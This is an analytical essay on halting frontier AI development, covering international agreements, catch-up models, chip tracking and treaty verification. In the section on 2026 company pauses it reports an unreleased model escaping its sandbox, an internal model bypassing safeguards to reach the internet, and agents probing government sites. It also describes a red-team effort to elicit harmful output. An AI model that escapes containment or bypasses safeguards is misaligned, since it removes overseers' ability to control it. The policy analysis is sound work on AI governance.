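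Rivals also limit how long one country can stop. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, in line with the rough estimate from Amodei's figures, but it thinks an international agreement could allow a halt of years or possibly decades.

Even an international agreement may weaken with time if countries keep acquiring chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause and monitor each other, but each has to worry about a secret or sudden advance by the other. As compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster, so the other country has less time to respond before it loses its position. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement until about month 19. Adding matching safety research that each can verify extends this to about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends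 it to about month 32.

These numbers come from an example with assumed inputs, so they are not a forecast for the United States and China. But the mechanism is a good reason to doubt that a pause designed for one year would still work in its fifth. Governments planning a long halt would have to limit the growth in chips, keep improving their monitoring, or both.

More chips would also make the end of a halt more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that if an agreement collapsed, compute that nobody could use for development during the halt would suddenly become available, and progress might then be extremely fast. A long halt on training that allowed chip production to continue could therefore replace gradual progress with a sudden jump.

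Scher and colleagues want no fixed end to a halt and expect that it might last decades. They accept that five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they think that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that governments can shorten a long halt if the problem is solved early. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also thinks that the world needs many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, but would slowly resume it if China were determined to race ahead regardless. Amodei wants only a slower pace, and reserves the right to extend his company's six-week delay if its safety work is not ready in January. They disagree largely about how hard it will be to make AI safe.

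### Conditions for ending a halt

Governments may hesitate to start a halt if they do not know how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that would end entirely once a specified goal was achieved. Most say how long they last or how a country may leave.

Finke considers several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute, which governments could raise in steps. He asks how accurately each would reflect a real fall in risk, how easily the parties could verify that it had occurred, how much sovereignty they would keep, and whether earlier treaties offer good precedents. His judgements are qualitative:

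| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
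| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

An end date for a halt is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the halt to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it. An absence of incidents is a poor condition for lifting a halt too. Weaker models might behave well during the halt, but that wouldn't show how stronger ones would behave, and an opponent of lifting the halt could cause an incident deliberately.

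Most supporters of a halt care about progress in safety, but it is hard to turn that into a test for ending the halt. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments would have made a mistake if they had ended a halt because of the first result.

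Governments could instead let a council of experts decide when to end the halt. But a council that judged only the risk of human extinction might approve ending it while a member government was still worried about mass unemployment, and governments might refuse to join if outsiders could overrule them.

Withdrawal clauses let countries protect themselves, but can cause disputes. North Korea used the clause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke recommends such a clause only because a country outside the agreement might catch up. He suggests four months' notice, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A member that gave notice when an outsider began building would be free to act at about the time the outsider finished.

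Finke mainly recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the restrictions until conditions were met, such as years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

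Finke's halt would lapse after five years unless the United States and China both agreed to extend it, so either country could let it end even if the other thought AI was not yet safe enough. Scher and colleagues intend their halt to continue until the danger has passed.

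## Who halts: one company, one country, the United States and China, or all states

The agreements proposed by Finke and by Scher and colleagues depend on the United States and China, but the halts in 2026 were decisions by single companies. For each possible actor, it matters whether it could stop and whether stopping would serve the purpose of a halt. For most advocates, that purpose is to gain time to learn how to control more powerful AI before anyone builds it.

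### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test a model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

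OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a few days later. By 11 September, so many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to keep enough computing power for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The August pause had not reduced the use of AI, and nobody had intended it to.

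Later that month OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models. Lotz attributes the delay to an internal model that bypassed its security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

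Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger. Amodei said the company had raised the standard of alignment and security it required before training a new generation of models, and did not yet meet it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work during the delay, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated clusters, to make the weights harder to steal, and dealt with more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei acknowledged that the smaller experiments still under way would recover some of the lost time. Diario TI notes that he presented these measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

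Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising about $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press. One day's trading is poor evidence of what the delay will cost, but it counts against the idea that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down.

A company can therefore stop for some weeks, but Anthropic has become less willing to promise a longer halt. Its published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

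Carlsmith says a company "burns a lead" when it slows down while it is far enough ahead to do so without falling behind. The new policy still allows this kind of restraint. But a lead of a few months leaves little room to slow down, since a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If every company races to build a lead to burn later, all of them may end up with less time.

A company that stops might still change what its rivals do. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks the leading company has the most influence, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points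 to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that a company in second place has some influence too. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in drawing rivals into a race for superintelligence to improve their safety practices. Amodei's evidence comes from recruitment by a company at the frontier, and may not apply to one that has stopped and has no new model for recruits to work on.

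Companies could also try to stop together. Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult. One difficulty, as Altman and Brockman complain in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's November essay, is that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they say the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and propose a common scale for measuring progress. The scale would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI will publish its own perplexity figures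 over time.

Published figures would help companies judge whether their rivals were keeping to a joint pause, but companies could still miss a rival that withheld its best model and that model's score.

### How long one country's lead lasts

A government can order all its companies to stop at once, so none of them loses ground to a domestic rival. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of regulation, because a basic job of the state is to secure coordination that private actors will not manage on their own. He thinks developers should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and should not proceed until a neutral third party certifies it. A national halt leaves open the harder question of what foreign developers do in the meantime.

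Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, answers it with a simple model of a leading country and a follower separated by a capability gap, G. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader, for example by adopting its methods, and this closes a fixed share, d, of the gap each month. Its total speed is

a + dG

When the leader halts, the gap begins to shrink at that speed. As G gets smaller, so does dG, because less remains to copy, and the follower slows down. Just before it draws level, it is moving forward almost entirely through its own research. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

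T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Here ln is the natural logarithm. People who give a lead in months usually ignore the slowdown and mean G/(a + dG), the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present position if it kept its present speed.

Suppose the lead is six months and both countries were advancing equally fast before the halt. If one unit of capability is what each gained in a month, G is 6 and a + dG is 1. For the follower to need twelve months to catch up, a must be about 0.20 and d about 0.133, because dG/a is then about 3.9, the logarithm of 4.9 is about 1.59, and 1.59 divided by 0.133 is about 12.

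| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's model assumes, rather than shows, that a six-month lead lasts a year. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan works backwards from them to calculate that about four-fifths of the follower's progress must come from copying. If the true share were half, the same lead would last a little over eight months, and with no copying it would last six. Nobody has measured the share, and Gan describes his calibration as illustrative. DeepSeek's success in 2025 with a reported fraction of the usual compute suggests that Chinese developers' own research may be stronger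 than the example assumes, unless that success also came largely from copying.

In the fuller version of the model, compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The estimate of a year therefore depends heavily on China's shortage of chips.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap changes each month by

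v − a − dG

and settles towards (v − a)/d. The follower never overtakes as long as v is at least equal to a, its own research speed. If v is lower, and both countries continue indefinitely, the follower eventually overtakes. In the example, the leader could drop to a fifth of its former speed and remain ahead. But if it merely halved its speed, the gap would shrink towards 2.2 units, and a later halt would then buy less than seven months instead of twelve. Slowing down uses up some of the time that a government might want for a full stop.

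In the fuller version, the leader normally spends half its compute on research into more capable models, but it could stay ahead by spending as little as about 0.86 per cent. If the leader spent 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. These figures depend on the assumption that, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed.

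Governments can try to lengthen the catch-up time by controlling chip exports, which reduces a, or by better protecting model weights and methods, which reduces d. In the simple example, halving either a or d would extend the catch-up time from a year to a little over sixteen months. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced methods to steal and less capable models to distil (train their own models on the outputs of). The formula already includes this effect, so adding it to the year would count it twice.

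Amodei would combine domestic limits with export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both defend a limited slowdown, and their argument weakens as the length of the halt approaches the time China would need to catch up.

Whether a national halt would also make the world safer depends on what happens after the leader restarts. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both countries do so. A one-year pause by the leader alone would bring nearly all the benefit of a joint one.

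That result assumes that the danger ends as soon as either country completes its development, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone else. If the other country continues to completion regardless, most of the gain disappears. Even a joint two-year pause then leaves a 79 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. Supporters of a halt by one country therefore need to explain how a safe leader would make a careless follower safe too.

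Some national rules could increase the danger. In the simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk, or a delay before developers may use a new model for research, lowers the leader's own chance of a catastrophe but raises the world's. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of its development, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is one such delay, though its effect would depend on its length and on how close the follower was.

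### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A longer halt needs the rival's participation. Carlsmith thinks that rival governments may be in a stag hunt, where each side wants to stop if the other does but will race if it doubts that the other will stop. Many people assume instead that rival governments would never stop together because they face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

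In one thought experiment, two countries could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a world order that favours you. If the competitor builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and if humanity survives, the world order favours them. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the order would be somewhere between the two.

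If the competitor is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, because doing so would lower the risk and improve the outcome if humanity survived. If the competitor is not, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Whether the better world order is worth that risk depends on how much you dislike the alternatives, and Carlsmith does not put values on them.

Suppose a government values extinction at 0, a surviving world that it leads at 100, and a shared order at the midpoint between its own leadership and its rival's. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values are then as follows.

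| What the two countries do | A world led by the rival is worth 50 | A world led by the rival is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 67.5 | 45 |
| This country rushes alone | 50 | 50 |
| Both rush | 35 | 25 |
| The rival rushes alone | 20 | 0 |

A government that values its own leadership at 100 and a rival-led world at 50 is in a stag hunt. It does better to go slowly if its rival does (67.5 against 50) and to rush if its rival rushes (35 against 20). A government that regards the rival's leadership as no better than extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma. It does better to rush whatever its rival does, although it would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. On these numbers, a government is in the stag hunt, the more hopeful of the two games, if it considers life under its rival at least about a ninth as good as its own leadership.

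The type of game also depends on how much going slowly reduces the risk. If going slowly reduced the chance of extinction only to 40 per cent, mutual restraint would be worth 45 in the first column, less than the 50 from rushing alone, and even that government would face a prisoner's dilemma. So people who doubt that extra time would improve safety much should also doubt that the countries are in a stag hunt.

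Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, each government values strategic control four times as much as surviving without it, and he says that no evidence guides these values. If governments valued control only as much as survival, his formulas would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, for cases where a second reckless project adds more risk than its benefits justify.

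All this assumes that leaders believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is imaginary would rush regardless and would not want an agreement. Carlsmith considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because the two sides no longer both prefer mutual restraint. Washington and Beijing have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, but that is little evidence of how either would rank the outcomes in the table.

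In a stag hunt, each government mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back, and officials who announce that the rival is bound to cheat may cause the race they expect. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must also remove the advantage of cheating, for example by having each government monitor its rival and restart development if the rival does.

Detection need not be close to certain to remove the incentive to cheat. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying, because a cheat who is caught ends up in an ordinary race. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Leaders who believe one successful breakout could be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of detection, and the required monitoring becomes more expensive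 as chips accumulate during the pause.

### Plan A and its critics

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a joint halt in detail, in a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Development continues under the agreement until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and then they pause it for five years. They restart in 2040 and build superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, according to the project.

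Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research transparent. The plan also tries to slow improvements in algorithms while compute continues to grow, presumably because inspectors can track new chips more easily than new ideas.

The schedule places the full pause late, when AI would be far more capable than it is today. Dickens expects a pause at human level to be harder than one now, so he would have reason to object to the date. But the plan gives the two governments six years to practise inspections and build confidence before they have to stop.

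Critics commenting on the announcement of Plan A concentrated on research. One argued that if researchers can still communicate freely, somebody will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, making inspections of giant data centres useless. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, and pointed out that the US government has restricted publication on military radar and nuclear weapons for decades. A co-author of the plan replied that it already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. He was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared, but feared that restricting speech would make the public worse at judging the risks of AI and developers' safety claims.

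Another commenter doubted that small groups could make such a discovery. He estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but cited no source. Much of the dispute depends on this figure, because if it is right, controlling clusters also controls most research.

Secrecy also has a drawback. Suppose inspectors from both governments sat in every laboratory and learned of an extremely efficient method that the public didn't know about. Either government could then secretly run superintelligent AI, and the agreement would survive only if each refused to do so without being able to check the other. Publishing new methods would avoid giving the two governments this private advantage, but it would also make every method available to countries outside the agreement.

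An employee of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, worked on the scenario for months and still preferred a different plan. He would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which he thinks might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A related criticism is that Plan A deliberately holds back algorithms while chips pile up, so an unexpected breakthrough would have a much larger effect than if chips were scarce. This is a serious weakness, and the AI Futures Project itself warns about the compute that would become available if an agreement collapsed.

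Others wanted a halt of more than 25 years, which the scenario includes as an alternative called Plan S. One critic would use the time to raise human intelligence, arguing that people may be as far from understanding alignment as the Ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. An author answered that enhancing most of the population would take at least two generations and that smarter people might race faster, but he conceded that Plan S might still be better than Plan A. Even the shorter, five-year pause is much longer than Gan finds cooperation can last in his example, so it would need cheaper monitoring or other measures to hold.

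### What the other states could do

An agreement between the United States and China would leave more than 190 states outside it. Some might join willingly, but others might stay out to profit from the halt or because they distrusted both powers. A hold-out could buy chips and build its own data centres, perhaps within months, or invite developers to move from countries that had stopped. It could also train existing open models further.

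Most hold-outs would start with very little hardware. A developer with 10,000 chips would need forty to sixty months for an Astra-scale run, but if methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, that would fall to about four and a half to seven months after two years. Methods would probably improve more slowly if the leading laboratories had stopped, but governments could not rely indefinitely on a hold-out's lack of hardware.

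Gan wrote the catch-up formula for a single strong follower, but it also applies to a weaker one, which gives a further reason for caution. If a country did only a twentieth as much research as the follower in the earlier example, with the same starting gap and copying rate, it would need about 33 months to catch up instead of 12. That is less than three times as long, because the country could still copy most of what it needed. The calculation overstates how quickly a hold-out without chips could catch up, since it could not make much use of copied methods.

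A halt on frontier training could work without every state if its members controlled the chip supply. The United States and China would need to be joined by the few governments that host the makers of advanced chips and of the machines that print them. Together they could block sales to anyone outside the agreement. The remaining governments could then do little harm, at least until they built their own factories or smuggled in enough chips.

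The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a precedent for using trade this way. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out meant losing a market, and nearly every country eventually took part. An AI agreement could similarly reserve chips for members that accepted inspections, so that a government that refused the rules would lose access to chips.

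Refusing to sell chips works only if the main suppliers agree to do it. China is developing its own chip industry, so a halt without China could not depend on this measure. Export controls might slow Chinese developers, as Amodei hopes, but they would not stop them.

Carlsmith lists several models for enforcement among states, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. None has a national government's powers, so states would have to enforce a halt on one another.

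Proposals to use force mostly concern a state that is close to building something dangerous and has not responded to milder pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence between great powers called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if necessary, go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Carlsmith mentions a cooperative version, in which countries deliberately build their data centres in places or ways that leave them open to attack if the agreement breaks down.

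Threats of this kind are most plausible against a large training cluster in a state that cannot retaliate. Such a cluster is hard to hide and expensive to replace, and losing it might set a government back years. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so the threat might not be believable. An attacker could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden one and start a war needlessly.

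A chip embargo or an air strike would do little to stop people from running a dangerous model they had already downloaded. Because a copy needs only a few chips to run, stopping these people would take the cooperation of nearly every state, including those that had no part in building the model.

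## Testing whether a halt could be enforced

If the United States, China and most other governments wanted to halt frontier training but trusted one another no more than they do today, anyone who broke the halt would have to evade inspectors. Fithian told Nautilus that the size of a frontier run favours the inspectors, because it would be very hard to train a model like Astra while pretending to use the chips for something else. How long that advantage lasts depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs and how many the inspectors have failed to find.

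### The draft treaty and the ways it could fail

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments cap the size of training runs, gather AI chips into monitored sites, track new chips from the factory, check what the chips are doing, and restrict research that would make the cap useless. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. The treaty also supports each country's own efforts to check on the other, so neither would have to rely solely on a common inspectorate.

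Barnett, one of the treaty's authors, later worked out how such a regime could fail. The table matches his technical pathways to failure with the five tasks and gives his judgement of how hard each failure would be to reverse.

| Task | What would defeat it | Reversing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap training runs | Better methods, or a new kind of AI, produce dangerous models below the cap | Almost impossible |
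| Gather existing chips | Smugglers or governments hide too many chips | Difficult |
| Gather existing chips | Developers learn to train across many small sites | Difficult |
| Follow new chips | Chip making spreads to many more factories | Difficult |
| Check chip use | Cheats subvert the monitors, or governments stop trusting them | Possible |
| Restrict research | Research continues despite the ban | Difficult |

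The treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires the coalition to approve and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone may keep sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen would pass 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. One legal cluster is therefore little threat to the ban. The approval rule is much weaker, since anyone with sixteen chips could break it within days without an inspector watching.

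### Finding the chips that already exist

The coalition's police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, mandatory reports and electricity use to find existing chips. They would also rely on whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Fithian thinks chips leave "paper trails a mile long", because they are expensive and a business that hides a purchase from the tax authorities loses a large deduction.

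That is a good argument about businesses, but smugglers and governments do not care about the deduction, and Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, neither chip exporters nor officials at the US Department of Commerce then had a reliable way to track chips after export. Any count of smuggled chips is therefore a rough estimate.

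Governments could deliberately make a halt harder to enforce. A state that expects one might stockpile chips so that it has some when the restrictions begin. Some states already have chips in military data centres that they would rather not declare. Even a government that declares all its chips must convince its rivals that it has done so.

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which helps inspectors. But Barnett points out that they could find a large share of the chips and still miss enough for a large training run. Suppose the world has ten million chips like those that trained Astra. If inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would remain, enough for an Astra-scale run in four to six months. If they found 99.9 per cent, the remaining 10,000 chips would need forty to sixty months for the same run. In the earlier example of a country with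 only 100,000 chips, finding 99 per cent was enough to prevent training, so the share that inspectors must find rises as the world's stock grows.

The calculation assumes that the hidden chips can work together. Smuggled chips would probably be scattered among many owners who did not know one another, which would make them much less useful for one large training run. A government could instead put all its hidden chips in one building. Barnett considers this easier to reverse than widespread smuggling, because a government that changes its mind can open the building, though persuading it could take a lot of political effort.

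*Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, a Substack essay, is more pessimistic about any plan that leaves chips in use. Its author expects that it will become harder to rule out that someone is building a dangerous system on the remaining compute, and that governments will be tempted to spy on people to make sure, or to build such a system themselves. Governments that demanded complete certainty would have to destroy most of their chips, but those that only wanted to catch runs of Astra's size could keep them.

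### Following new chips from the factory

Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track chips as factories make them than to find chips already sold, because so few factories and suppliers are involved. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes all the most advanced chip-printing (lithography) machines, needs 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship one, according to Mint's version of an article by three supporters of a halt. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says the machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan, where many of them are in use.

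Other parts of the supply chain may be more convenient for inspectors. According to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. They also used about 90 per cent of its advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory into one unit, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, which makes the processors.

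The factories that print advanced processors mostly serve customers outside AI, such as phone makers. Closing them would also stop the supply of phones, so inspectors would have to check what each production line was making. Packaging plants and memory makers work almost entirely for AI, so governments could limit their output with much less harm to everyone else. This difference may shrink. *Measured from the feed* projects that AI's share of advanced processor production will rise considerably as the industry moves to a newer manufacturing process.

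Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips even if the same factory makes both, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

China is the obvious place for a second supply chain to develop. Fithian says China has come closest to making everything at home, but still needs foreign components and can make only the second-best type of lithography machine. He thinks a superpower that openly refused a halt could be slowed down a lot but not easily stopped. If it had agreed to a halt, it would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain in secret. Barnett also considers a simpler way of making AI chips that wouldn't need a giant factory. He thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

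Governments could thus leave the supply chain alone for some years and probably still be able to control it. But each year they wait adds to the stock of chips they would later have to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips are in monitored sites, inspectors need to tell training from inference and check that any training is approved. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (June 2025) listed what a treaty could verify "today or in the near future", including how much compute a country has, how it divides that compute between training and inference, where the chips are (roughly or precisely), and where training data came from.

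Much depends on how far away the "near future" is. Fithian says people are still developing the verification tools, which will probably take some time to become really solid. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up that development so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They are not sure that even a slowdown would do more good than harm, but they think the tools are worth having.

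Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips would report what the chips were doing, which would allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one such device. Each chip would contain many small circuits, perhaps a thousand, that stop working unless they receive a fresh licence, for example twice a day. A circuit generates a new random number for each licence, and the licensing authority signs it with a secret key. The circuit then checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the silicon. Because the number changes each time, an old licence can't be reused. The design is for future chips and would not affect the millions already sold. It would also only control whether a chip runs, so the authority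 would need another way to learn what the chip was running.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown need not wait for years of such engineering. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", which needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

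However, those inspectors work for the plant's own government, while a frontier laboratory would be admitting inspectors from a rival government. Chinese inspectors who could stop a training run could also learn about its methods. Whole-lab inspection would work well for a known company, but it would not reveal a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers is probably right that governments could start with human inspectors and improve the tools later, if they were prepared to lose some secrets.

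Governments that lost trust in the monitors could demand full sight of every workload before resorting to a complete shutdown.

### Training across many small sites

All these checks cover only large sites, so they would miss a training run spread over many small ones. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of a model for a while before the sites combine their results. The sites exchange far less data than chips in one building do, so they can use slower connections.

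With today's methods, inspectors still have the advantage. An Astra-scale run, at around 500,000 chip-months, would need about 42,000 chips to finish within a year. With sixteen chips in each legal cluster, the organiser would need about 2,600 clusters, at a total cost of about $1.3 billion. A project that size would be extremely difficult to keep secret, and the real one would probably have to be larger, because these figures leave out any speed lost between distant clusters.

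Barnett suggests several responses if the methods improve. Governments could lower the number of chips allowed in an unmonitored cluster, or cap its memory, which would limit the size of the model it can train. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run, though he thinks competent adversaries might hide them. Intelligence agencies could also look for the people involved. Researchers at his institute, MIRI, are still studying how to detect such projects, which is the subject of its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

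### How fast the necessary run shrinks

The greatest threat to all of this is algorithmic progress, because it reduces the number of chips that an evader has to hide. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall a hundredfold is

ln 100 / ln r

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. A hundredfold fall takes about 4.2 years at r = 3 and about 1.1 years at r = 60.

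The estimates differ so much partly because "a given capability" can mean different things. A narrow measure compares how much compute two methods need to predict text equally well. A broad measure compares an older model with a newer, smaller one that gets the same score on practical tests. It also includes gains from better training data, further training after pretraining, and anything the newer model learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Developers can also tune small models for the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

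An evader can use every improvement the broad measure counts, so a narrow estimate would understate the danger. But copying, which means learning from a stronger model's outputs, is only possible if a stronger model exists. During a halt, copying would help small developers match models like Astra and would then stop helping. If much of the sixtyfold figure comes from copying, progress beyond the frozen frontier would be slower than that figure suggests.

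The third column of the next table shows when, at these rates, sixteen chips, the largest cluster the treaty allows without monitoring, could train a model as capable as Astra within a year. The last column gives the date for a more capable model that would need ten times Astra's compute with today's methods. Sixteen chips are about 2,600 times too few for the first model and 26,000 times too few for the second.

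| Yearly fall in needed compute | Years to a hundredfold fall | Years until 16 chips match Astra | Years until 16 chips match a run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The table counts each of Astra's chips as one H100. They were probably faster. If each was equivalent to three H100s, every date in the last two columns would be a year later at the threefold rate and about three months later at the sixtyfold rate.

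*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of operations or chips below which a run becomes too small to police. Under the draft treaty, that number is roughly sixteen chips. Nobody knows whether a run ten times the size of Astra's would produce a dangerous model, but if it would, the treaty's hardware rules alone would last between two and a half and nine years. The only way to extend that period without inspecting ever smaller groups of chips is to slow the research.

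### Slowing the fall by restricting research

Scher (2026) asks how governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable. He distinguishes secret state projects, established companies that everyone can see, and individual academics who continue out of conviction. He lists 28 possible measures, some of which are not ready for use.

Chip monitoring would catch only part of the research. Barnett counted how much compute developers had used to devise the improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and about half of the improvements had needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Barnett's finding casts doubt on the estimate, made by a commenter on Plan A, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

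The commenter may still be partly right, because a count of improvements does not measure how much each one mattered. Engineers report that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher also cites research finding that several of the most important improvements behave differently at small and large scale. A researcher working in secret with eight chips could therefore have promising ideas without being able to tell which would work in a frontier model.

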